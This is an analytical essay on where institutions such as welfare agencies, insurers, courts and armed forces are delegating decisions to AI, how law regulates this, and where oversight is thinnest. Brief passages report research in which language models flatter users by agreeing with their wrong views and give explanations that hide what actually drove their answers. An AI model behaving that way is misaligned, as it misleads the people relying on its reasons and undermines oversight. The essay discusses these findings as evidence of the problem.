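| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A high-risk system decides or helps to decide | Notice that it is in use |
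| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, human review and a chance to contest |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | A business replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Notice, an explanation, and often an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Illinois employment law, since January 2026 | An employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring | Notice |

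The GDPR bars organizations from making important decisions about people by machine alone unless a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. The *SCHUFA* ruling extended this to scores that a lender nearly always follows. In 2025 the same court heard the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the scoring company had used the data, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to see the details and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

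The EU's AI Act would help people at an earlier stage, by requiring organizations to tell them when a high-risk system is deciding or helping to decide about them in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The requirement was due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, police, immigration and border agencies will register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, and the act doesn't cover military or national security uses.

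Britain used to have the same prohibition as the EU. Its 2025 act now lets organizations make most significant decisions by machine, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, reach a human and contest the result. These rules are reasonable for routine decisions that people can easily check. But they rely on people to complain afterwards, and the Medicare figures suggest that most won't.

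American states mostly regulate one kind of decision at a time. California's privacy rules cover businesses but not government agencies. Illinois's law only requires notice, but unlike most of the others, it applies even if a manager makes the final choice. An executive order of December 2025 may discourage states from passing more such laws. Mackler says that states could face lawsuits and lose federal money under the order if the administration considers their rules burdensome.

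In practice, it is hard for a person to prove that most of these rights apply. If a caseworker signs the decision, the applicant has to show that the caseworker almost always follows the system or didn't meaningfully review the case. The evidence for this is how often caseworkers override the system and how long they spend on each case, and only the institution has those figures. The woman in the *SCHUFA* case benefited from a court's finding about how her lender behaved, which few applicants can get.

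### Where secrecy and few appeals coincide

Decisions by armed forces and intelligence agencies are the hardest for outsiders to see or challenge. These institutions are outside the US federal inventory of AI uses and the EU AI Act, and a person on a target list has no way to appeal. Immigration and border agencies come next. They disclose some of their systems but decide themselves which ones need safeguards. Many of the people they affect are abroad, in detention or afraid to attract attention, and someone who has already left the country gains little from a correction a year later.

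When a welfare office uses a model to choose whom to investigate, a claimant may never learn why she was picked and usually can't appeal the choice. She can appeal if the check costs her money, but not if she only spends a week looking for bank statements. Job applicants whom employers reject in screening also seldom get a reason and usually have nobody to appeal to.

Health insurers are more open than any of these institutions in one respect, because patients are told when they are refused and can appeal. Medicare Advantage also adds an outside reviewer. Few patients appeal, but researchers can count how many do. No similar count exists for the travelers, claimants and job applicants whom software sorts before anyone makes a formal decision.

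## Does the history of numbers carry over to today's AI?

The distrusted experts in Porter's history defended themselves with rules that outsiders could check. If a distrusted agency can't defend its use of AI the same way, it has less reason to adopt AI, and Porter's history is a poor guide to which agencies will.

A number protected an official under attack because the rule behind it was public, any competent person got the same answer from the same facts, and critics could repeat the calculation. A rule can have only some of these features. For example, clerks who use a secret table will all get the same answer, but nobody outside the office can check it.

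### The same prisoner, assessed in three ways

The forger from the 1970s whose risk score was six could count his own points using the published list, because the parole board used a formula. If the board had overlooked his high school diploma, he could show that his score should have been seven.

Suppose the board instead trains a statistical model on the records of 100,000 released prisoners, and the model puts his chance of reoffending at 31%. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, contrasts such models with earlier AI, which applied clear rules that people had written. A trained model can have millions of parameters, and nobody can follow how they combine to produce a result. Every examiner who enters the same facts still gets 31%. The prisoner can't work it out himself, but his lawyer's expert could if the board handed over the model. (Some trained models are simple enough to print on a page.)

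Suppose a language model reads the prisoner's whole file and writes a page recommending release after 18 months. The board can publish its instructions to the model, but an instruction such as "consider the offense, the record and the prisoner's prospects" doesn't set how much each factor counts. The board would then be roughly where it was in 1972, when it had published 27 factors without weights for them.

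The answer may also change when someone asks again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model recommends release in 99% of runs on a clear case, two runs will disagree about 2% of the time. If it recommends release in 60% of runs on a borderline case, two runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even if the board takes the majority answer from 11 runs, two such majorities will disagree about 37% of the time. The board could save one version of the model and fix its settings so that the same file nearly always produces the same text, but an irrelevant change in the file's wording could still reverse a borderline recommendation. Human examiners disagree too, so the model might be more consistent than they are, but it would have to be as consistent as the table to give the board the same protection.

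An AI's answer can also depend on the views of the person asking, which mechanical objectivity was supposed to prevent. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) cites research in which language models tended to agree with a user's stated view even when it was wrong. An examiner who writes "this man seems dangerous to me" may therefore get a harsher recommendation than a colleague who only attaches the file.

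The reasons a model gives are a weaker defense of its recommendation than they look. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Newer models' explanations may leave out less. Still, a prisoner who reads a persuasive page about his prospects can't tell whether the reasons on it produced the recommendation.

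| | Scoring formula | Trained statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule public? | Yes, if the agency publishes it | Only if it is simple and not secret | The instructions can be, but they don't settle the result |
| Does any competent user get the same answer? | Yes, from the same facts | Yes, from the same facts and version | Not reliably, since wording and chance matter |
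| Can others repeat it? | With pencil and paper | With access to the model | With the same version, settings and text |

The history of numbers carries over well to published formulas, partly to statistical models, and poorly to a language model that decides alone. An agency could avoid some of the language model's problems by combining it with a published formula. In a food assistance claim, the model could extract the hours of regular and irregular overtime from the pay slips, and the formula could then decide the claim. The applicant could dispute the hours, as she could if a clerk had copied them wrongly.

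### Cheap judgment for trusted institutions

Language models may appeal most to the kinds of experts who were able to refuse formulas. The British actuaries and the French engineers wanted to keep treating each case on its merits, which a fixed rule would have prevented. Experts can use a language model and still do this. A judge who would never accept a points table for damages, for example, can ask for a draft judgment and change whatever she dislikes.

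Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI now produces "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost, while legitimacy and reliable checking have become scarce. If so, courts and professional bodies have something scarce that AI companies lack, and they may be tempted to put their names on judgments they didn't make. Their workloads add to the temptation. Balkinization's *When and How Should Courts Use AI* (2024) points out that lower American courts have far more cases than the Supreme Court and far fewer resources for each.

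University admissions could change in a similar way. Michigan had to hire dozens more people to read its applicants' files, but a language model could read every essay cheaply. It would seem to offer individual consideration at the cost of a formula, though rejected applicants might well object that nobody had considered them.

Niu compares AI with the ministers and eunuchs of imperial China, who chose which documents reached the emperor and drafted his replies. The emperor kept the right to decide, but they did much of the governing. Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that more capable and more digitized states had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suspects that such states deal with failures internally before the public hears of them. These states may also simply make fewer mistakes, which would produce the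 same pattern in the data.

Trusted institutions, then, would probably delegate decisions to language models in practice without doing so formally. This would leave few traces, so a survey of official AI systems could make these institutions look more resistant than they are.

### Do outsiders need to follow the calculation?

The three tests may be too strict, because numbers impressed many people who couldn't follow them. Few citizens could check the Corps' interest rates. Judges have struggled with experts' calculations too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

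Caputo argues that American law has long dealt with this problem by having courts check an agency's records and reasons instead of redoing its science. If such checks were enough for human experts, they might also be enough for a model that nobody fully understands.

A machine can also look impartial even if it is hard to check, because it has no relatives or future employers to favor. An agency that uses one can say that none of its officials chose whom to refuse, which was much of the appeal of the old formulas. The claim is only partly true, since officials chose the system and its instructions. But the parole board had also chosen which offenses to call serious, and its table still helped it in court.

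But AI may make this defense harder to keep up. A railroad needed its own economists to challenge the Corps effectively, whereas Caputo expects courts and the public to use AI to question large government records cheaply. If the agency's language model is available, a refused applicant's lawyer could run her file through it 100 times and show a judge that it approved her 45 times.

### Do people who distrust an institution prefer an algorithm?

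If looking impartial is enough, people who distrust officials should be relatively keen on algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich tested public attitudes in a preregistered experiment, with their predictions published beforehand. In April 2019, 572 members of a German-language volunteer panel read about how the European Union sets its yearly budget. One group read that politicians decided, another that an AI system decided alone, and a third that the AI made proposals for politicians to pass. All three groups saw the same budget.

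Participants rated the AI acting alone lowest. On five-point scales, it scored about half a point below the politicians on whether citizens had a say, and about a third of a point below them on the fairness of the process and acceptance of the decision. When politicians passed the AI's proposals, fairness and acceptance ratings were about the same as for politicians alone, but participants still thought citizens had less of a say.

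In Starke and Lünich's study, the AI scored 3.15 for achieving the budget's goals, and the politicians scored 3.37. The researchers had expected the AI to score higher, partly because earlier studies had found that people considered algorithms' decisions fairer. But the earlier research was mixed, and one study had found that people trusted humans more with tasks that seem to need human skills.

The EU result seems to count against Porter's argument, because participants already had a low opinion of the politicians' process. They gave it only 1.90 out of 5 for letting citizens take part, and using AI lowered that rating further. But dividing a budget is a political choice about what matters, and people may feel differently about a machine that decides whether they qualify for a grant. The participants were also volunteers, more educated than average, who answered before most people had used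 a chatbot.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't separate people who trust the EU from people who don't. Porter's argument doesn't require anyone to like algorithms. It requires distrust to make them relatively more attractive. Let *A* be the average rating of an algorithm's decision and *H* the rating of an official's, with *d* for a distrusted agency and *t* for a trusted one. The prediction is that

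(*A*<sub>d</sub> − *H*<sub>d</sub>) − (*A*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) > 0.

Suppose people rate a trusted agency's officials at 4.0 and its algorithm at 3.0, and a scandal-ridden agency's officials at 2.4 and its algorithm at 2.2. They prefer officials in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2, so distrust has helped the algorithm relative to the officials. An experiment on one institution can't detect this effect unless it also compares people with different levels of trust.

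In a 2021 study of American traffic enforcement, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser reported that Black participants were more favorable to automated enforcement, relative to enforcement by police officers, when they learned that the police force had few Black officers. Porter would predict this pattern. But a traffic camera applies a simple public rule, so the result may not extend to a language model.

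Newer work suggests that the kind of decision matters. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China. When an AI decision left citizens worse off, their view of its legitimacy depended most on whether someone was accountable for it. When they gained from the decision, the AI's effectiveness mattered more. The experiments concern the AI's qualities rather than distrust of the agency using it, but the results are a problem for an agency that wants AI to protect it from blame. It most needs that protection when it refuses people, which is also when people most want someone to be accountable.

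None of these experiments tested the audiences that mattered most in Porter's history, which were congressional committees, courts and rival agencies. These audiences may judge an algorithm quite differently from a survey panel.

### Albania's AI minister

On September 11, 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a government minister. Diella would handle public procurement, a process vulnerable to bribery in which the government buys goods and services from private companies. IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* quotes Rama's promise that tender decisions would be "passed into the hands of Diella" and become "100% incorruptible". Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that the system would award all public tenders.

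Albania is an example of a distrusted government turning to AI for impartiality. The government was also under outside pressure, because Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030 and has to reduce corruption to get in.

The government soon described a smaller role. A week later, an animated Diella told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Alfapress' summary of *New York Times* reporting from early 2026 says that in practice Diella was helping people apply for government services online. This may well have reduced small bribes, but it didn't involve awarding contracts.

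Prosecutors then began investigating the agency that built Diella, which moved attention from the machine to the people who control it. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) describes measures against eight people in December 2025, including the agency's director. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. By August 2026 prosecutors hadn't indicted anyone, and the contract to develop Diella wasn't among the suspect tenders.

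On November 17, 2026, Rama presented a new procurement model. The government's account, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that people will keep making the decisions and that work on the new electronic system is only about to start. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026), however, ran the headline that everything would pass through Diella. Diella is supposed to collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registers and help supervise technical specifications and bid evaluation. The economy minister wants AI in procurement by autumn of next year, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. So more than a year after Diella's appointment, Albania has formally delegated no tender decisions to it.

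Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary rules had already made procurement more competitive. He said the share of procurement procedures without competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before Diella had any part in tenders.

A published formula could have come closer to his original promise. Suppose the lowest bid gets 60 points for price, more expensive bids get proportionally fewer, and a checklist gives up to 40 points for quality. A company that bids €1 million and gets 20 points for quality has 80 in total. Its rival bids €1.2 million, gets 50 points for price and 36 for quality, and wins with 86. The losing company can check every step. If a language model instead compares the bids and rates the second company as better qualified, the loser can only rely on the government's assurance that nobody adjusted the model's instructions.

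The formula wouldn't stop an official from writing a specification that only a friend's company can meet. An AI minister wouldn't either, unless it could reject the specification and explain why in terms the officials' critics accepted.

### Who has to defend the reasoning?

Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, although AI can make this harder. For example, Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims couldn't defend risk scores that nobody had explained to them.

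Language models create a different problem, because they can supply a plausible reason for almost any outcome. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses chatbots that simulate reasoning, and thinks the principles of good administration demand more than reasons. A reason is supposed to limit what an agency does next. If a welfare office refuses a woman because her overtime is regular, it should refuse the next applicant with the same overtime and income, or explain the difference. A model that writes a new justification for each result doesn't hold the office to its earlier reasons.

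A defender of AI could answer that people also invent reasons afterward, and that courts usually examine an official's stated reasons, not her private thoughts. This is a good reply if the agency adopts the model's reason as its own and applies it consistently, which the agency could test. Suppose 200 draft refusal letters give regular overtime as the only reason. The agency changes the overtime in each file to a single unusual week, adjusts the income to match, and runs the model again. If the model still refuses 120 of the 200, at least some of those 120 letters give an incomplete or false reason, and the agency shouldn't send them.

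Pamuk wants governments to justify a decision system as a whole, in ordinary language and by standards that the public has settled politically. In Pamuk's view, telling people what would have changed the result isn't enough. Such an explanation helps an applicant who needs €500 more in the bank, but she has to take it on trust, and it doesn't tell her whether the requirement is fair. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to move house if they want to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Publishing all the technical details mostly helps experts.

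Under its "Catch and Revoke" policy, the US State Department has used AI since March 2025 to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Pamuk reports 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The department showed the students no evidence and didn't explain how it was using the AI, so they couldn't contest their own cases or the policy.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests a less demanding remedy. An agency that can't explain every output could publish stable principles for the system, send short letters giving reasons when the stakes are high, and offer a review that can change the result. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey are more pessimistic. They argue, as Hendrix (2026) describes in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, that the design of AI systems, from language models to automated decision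 tools, is incompatible with institutions such as the rule of law. That seems too sweeping, since an automated tool can apply a rule that everyone can read.

Caputo proposes a new kind of record for systems that nobody can read, in which an agency would keep each model's purpose, versions and test results on file. If an update changed the model enough to amend the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new public process. This matters most for language models, because a supplier's update could change who qualifies for a benefit without anyone rewriting the rules. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its systems properly, rather than on its expertise. A distrusted agency could defend itself with an audit instead of a formula, but its critics would have to trust the auditor.

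## Where will delegation spread fastest, and where will oversight be thinnest?

Nobody has measured what share of decisions AI settles. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) concludes that studies haven't yet shown that people widely follow AI in consequential decisions with little checking, because most ask about people's intentions or habits instead of observing their decisions. A forecast therefore has to start from judgments about what leads institutions to delegate and what holds them back.

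To make those judgments easier to criticize, the table below scores eight institutions on six equally weighted factors that should speed up delegation over the next three years or so. A 0 means the factor is absent or very weak, a 1 partial or mixed, and a 2 strong. Every score is a judgment, and a reasonable person could change many of them by a point. Scrutiny and weak standing come from the legitimacy explanation, and the other four factors come from its rivals. The scores mainly describe American institutions.

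| Institution | Scrutiny for uniformity or errors | Weak standing | Caseload per employee | Fast feedback or competition | No professional veto | Little power among those affected | Total (of 12) | Without the legitimacy factors (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State food assistance agency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Health insurer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Immigration agency | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
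| University admissions office | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Armed force | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Criminal court | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Hospital | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Central bank | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

### Reasons for the speed scores

Food assistance gets the only 2 for scrutiny, because Congress will charge states for high error rates. Most of the others get a 1 because they are judged on both patterns across cases and individual cases. Insurers now have to publish how often they refuse requests, so outsiders can compare them. MedCity News (2026) reports that among Medicare Advantage insurers, Elevance refused 5% of standard requests and UnitedHealth refused 17%. But states and courts also want a clinician to consider each patient. Criminal courts must treat similar offenders alike and still hear each one. Universities face complaints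 about unequal treatment, after years of rulings that favored individual review. Politicians want immigration officers to be consistent, while judges ask whether a particular refusal was reasonable. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals that readmit too many patients, but a malpractice suit concerns one patient. Armed forces get a 0 because outsiders rarely see enough targeting decisions to compare them.

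Central banks get 1 for scrutiny because some legislators want them to use a formula. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed setting the interest rate at

2 + *π* + 0.5(*π* − 2) + 0.5*y*,

where *π* is inflation and *y* is how far the economy's output is above its normal level, both in percent. With inflation at 3% and output at its normal level, the formula gives 5.5%. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publish a rule of its own and explain how it differed from Taylor's. The bill never became law. The Federal Reserve publishes what several such formulas recommend but doesn't have to follow any of them.

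Food assistance agencies and insurers have the weakest standing, so they score 2. Caseworkers are neither elected nor licensed, and the government publishes every state's error rate. An insurer keeps the money when it refuses to pay, so doctors and patients have little reason to trust its judgment. Immigration officers, admissions offices and central banks score 1. Courts leave immigration officers a lot of freedom, but many people don't trust the officers to use it well. Lawsuits have damaged the prestige of admissions offices. Central banks have legal independence, but nobody elected the people who set interest rates. Armed forces, hospitals and courts score 0. Americans have little confidence in their courts, but judges' authority doesn't depend on it.

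Food assistance agencies, insurers and immigration agencies have the most cases per employee (2). Axios reports that states are using AI partly to reduce benefit workers' caseloads. Admissions staff are very busy for a few months a year, lower courts have long lists of minor cases, hospital doctors see many patients, and military analysts fall behind mainly in wartime (1 each). The Federal Reserve schedules eight interest-rate meetings a year (0).

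Insurers see their costs within weeks and compete on price, and armed forces must keep up with their enemies (2 each). Food assistance agencies recheck a sample of cases, but the official error rates for fiscal 2025 came out almost nine months after the year ended, and the agencies have no rivals (1). Universities compete for students but never learn how rejected applicants would have done (1). Hospitals learn about some mistakes quickly and others slowly (1). Immigration agencies and courts seldom find out whether a person they refused or jailed would have caused any trouble, and central banks can wait a year or more for a change in interest rates to affect inflation (0 each).

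Immigration officers, soldiers and admissions staff have no license that lets them veto a new system (2). The merit-staff rule partly protects caseworkers, and some states require that a clinician make any decision to refuse care (1 each). Doctors and judges have much stronger protection, and the law has appointed policymakers set interest rates (0).

Food assistance applicants, foreign visitors, criminal defendants and people on a target list can do little to an institution that treats them badly (2). Insurers and universities also refuse people with money and lawyers, though each person faces the refusal alone (1). Hospitals treat powerful people too, and banks, governments and homeowners all watch interest rates (0).

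Admissions gets a 7, even though some offices read whole files, because language models have made that reading much less work. In 2025 Virginia Tech announced that an AI model would replace one of the two people who scored each applicant's essays, with a second person stepping in when the human and AI scores differed too much. It would be interesting to know the override share there, which would be easy to calculate.

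### What changes without legitimacy

If we leave scrutiny and weak standing out of the ranking, the armed force moves from joint fourth to first, and food assistance drops from first to a three-way tie for second. Courts, hospitals and central banks stay at the bottom, so slow delegation there would not help us much in deciding which explanation is right.

The result depends on how much the legitimacy factors count. If each has weight *w* relative to each of the other factors, food assistance scores 6 + 4*w* and the armed force scores 7. Food assistance scores higher when *w* is above 0.25, so it should move faster even if legitimacy matters only a third as much as cost or competition.

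This comparison distinguishes between the explanations better than any other in the table, but armed forces publish too little for anyone to check it. The table also isn't evidence for the legitimacy explanation, because the factors came from studying cases like these. That explanation can only be tested on decisions that institutions haven't made yet.

### Where mistakes will last

Oversight is likely to be thinner where decisions are secret, there are few appeals, reviewers are hurried, or the institution gains from its own mistakes. The scores for these four factors are also judgments.

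| Institution | Secrecy | Few appeals | Hurried reviewers | Gain from errors | Total (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Immigration agency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Health insurer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| State food assistance agency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| University admissions office | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hospital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Criminal court | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
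| Central bank | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Armed forces and immigration agencies score 2 because they often hide that they used a system. Central banks score 0 because they publish their decisions, reasons and minutes. The others score 1 because people may know that the institution uses software but can't see how it affected their own case. Michigan, for example, has described its food assistance tool but hasn't said how often it is wrong. Courts give their reasons in public, but a company may keep secret how a risk score works.

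People on a target list, most foreign visitors and most rejected students have no ordinary way to appeal (2). Nobody can appeal an interest-rate decision either, though markets react and legislators criticize it within minutes. Food assistance applicants and patients refused by an insurer can appeal but seldom do (1). Hospital patients can get a second opinion or sue (1). Defendants have strong rights to appeal, but most American convictions come from guilty pleas, in which defendants often give up those rights (1).

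Reviewers have very little time in some armed forces, at some insurers, and in visa interviews that last only a few minutes (2). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that the United States uses AI in its war against Iran to get information to commanders faster and speed up targeting, and that there has been little research on how people in the military respond to AI advice. Caseworkers, admissions readers, lower-court judges and hospital doctors are often rushed, but they usually see more of the case than a one-line recommendation (1). Central bankers have weeks to prepare for a meeting (0).

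Insurers gain most directly from mistakes, because they keep the money when they wrongly refuse to pay (2). Food assistance agencies also score 2. Suppose a caseworker can't tell whether a family qualifies for $300 a month. If she wrongly approves the claim, the $300 counts toward the state's main error rate, which doesn't include wrongful refusals. From October 2027, a state that pays 10% of benefits would also save $30 a month if she refused. The ACLU of Michigan worries about the same incentive, according to Michigan Public.

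A wrong refusal does an immigration agency little harm and can make it look tough (1). A mistaken strike may count as a success in an army's statistics, but it can kill allies or help the enemy recruit (1). American hospitals can bill for unnecessary tests, though they may have to pay for harmful mistakes (1). Courts, admissions offices and central banks gain nothing obvious from being wrong (0).

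Food assistance ranks first for speed but only fourth for thin oversight, partly because auditors, reporters and advocates are watching it. Insurers and immigration agencies are more worrying, because they are near the top of both tables.

The scores leave out a check that disappears when software replaces staff. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on research suggesting that public agencies benefit from employing people with different moral outlooks. A strict caseworker and a lenient one can correct each other, and either may refuse a bad order or report it. An office that uses one system for every case has less of this variety. But Schmitz and Bryson think agencies can use AI without weakening accountability. They want a named person to be responsible for each use, staff to be able to check that the system works,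 and agencies to avoid AI where it would damage their legitimacy or long-term stability. An agency that did all this would deserve a lower score than the table gives it.

### Will high-stakes delegation be slow?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in work where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 cases where machine learning is used to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods and a small set of hand-picked facts.

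Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. For example, the medical-records company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, partly because it considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

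This is a good reason to expect hospitals to delegate slowly, and the scores are consistent with it. It is less convincing for insurers and welfare agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They also point out that companies have often neglected safety when other people bore the consequences, as a patient does when an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a test.

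Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that new methods will spread slowly, and delegation could still spread quickly, because a table from the 1970s can settle as many cases as a new language model. They also expect that if a person has to approve every output, that person will often approve without really checking, or the organization will lose out to a less careful competitor. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so they make no forecast for the military, one of the two institutions where oversight looks thinnest.

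Agencies may also prefer old statistics for legitimacy, because simple models are easier to defend in front of a judge, as Porter would expect. If that is the reason, we would expect them to use simple models for decisions that people can appeal and more complex ones where nobody can challenge the result, as with hidden flags and watch lists. If the reason is safety, we would expect simple models in both cases.

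### What other forecasters expect

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a longer process, gradual disempowerment, in which companies replace workers with AI, grow richer, and use their wealth to influence governments and culture. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios, arguing that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

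That assumption matters less for the next three years than for the next thirty, since today's AI can already do much of the work of a benefits office. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the scores for "little power among those affected" should rise over time, even where the people affected now have influence. Governments might come to treat taxpayers more like welfare claimants. An early sign would be courts and legislatures taking longer to correct mistakes that harm middle-class people.

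Surveys of experts mostly ask about use, which is easier to count than delegation. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the panel's forecast for 2027 as 8%. To reach 18% three years later, the share would have to grow by about 31% a year.

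Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel moved toward expecting AI to matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. The older work-hours forecast is therefore probably too low. The panel also expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours by May.

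But institutions don't all delegate at the same speed, even when models are capable. An agency that needs public acceptance has to deal with a public that is more skeptical than the experts. In the same survey, 58% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the public.

Employees may start using AI before their institutions adopt it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that only 36% of public employees surveyed in Britain, 32% in the United States and 19% in the European Union said their organization had adopted AI, while larger shares used it individually. Among education employees in the EU, 86% used AI but only 22% said their organization had adopted it. Individual use can lead to delegation in practice, especially where professionals work alone and have a lot to read, so hospitals and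 courts could hand more decisions to AI than their low scores suggest.

### The argument among AI leaders

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued about whether people should ever give decision-making power to AI much more capable than themselves. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Mills quoted an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

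Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that AI must stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

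*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei. These executives sell products that automate decisions, so they have commercial reasons to sound reassuring about human control.

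Amodei's distinction works well for a car but less well for a benefits office. Deciding a food assistance claim is both a task that software could complete from start to finish and an act of government. A state could hand over its claims one task at a time without ever voting on whether to let AI govern. Elected legislators would still write the rules, which gives them real control if the rules settle most cases, but much less if a language model has to decide what "reasonable" or "good cause" means.

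"Human control" has a similar problem, because the phrase covers a caseworker who signs every recommendation in two seconds. None of the executives is reported as saying how often people must overrule a system to count as being in charge. If the scores are right, AI will be settling claims for groceries long before it takes over most life-critical decisions in hospitals.

### Six predictions

The penalties for food assistance errors offer the best chance to test the legitimacy explanation soon, because they differ between states. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that nine states had 2025 error rates low enough to owe nothing. Another six states and the District of Columbia had rates of at least 13.34%, which delays any payment. The other 35 states could have to pay from October 2027.

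The delay can give a state an incentive to have a higher error rate. A state that pays out $2 billion in benefits would owe $300 million in the first year if its error rate were 13.3%, but nothing that year if it were 13.4%.

Michigan, Nevada, West Virginia and Florida, the four known buyers of AI or machine learning to find errors, are all among the 35. This is only weak evidence, because four states picked at random from the 51 would all be among the 35 about 21% of the time.

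| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Data that will settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 12 states will have bought or built AI to find errors in food assistance cases | End of 2028 | 70% | State contracts, budgets and legislative testimony |
| 2. The share of the 35 states that have done so will be at least twice the share of the nine exempt states | End of 2028 | 60% | The same records, using the 2025 error rates |
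| 3. No state will have federal permission to let software refuse a food assistance application without a person deciding | End of 2028 | 85% | Waivers and guidance from the Department of Agriculture |
| 4. Patients and doctors will have appealed fewer than 15% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2026 | End of 2028 | 80% | Federal appeals data of the kind KFF analyzes |
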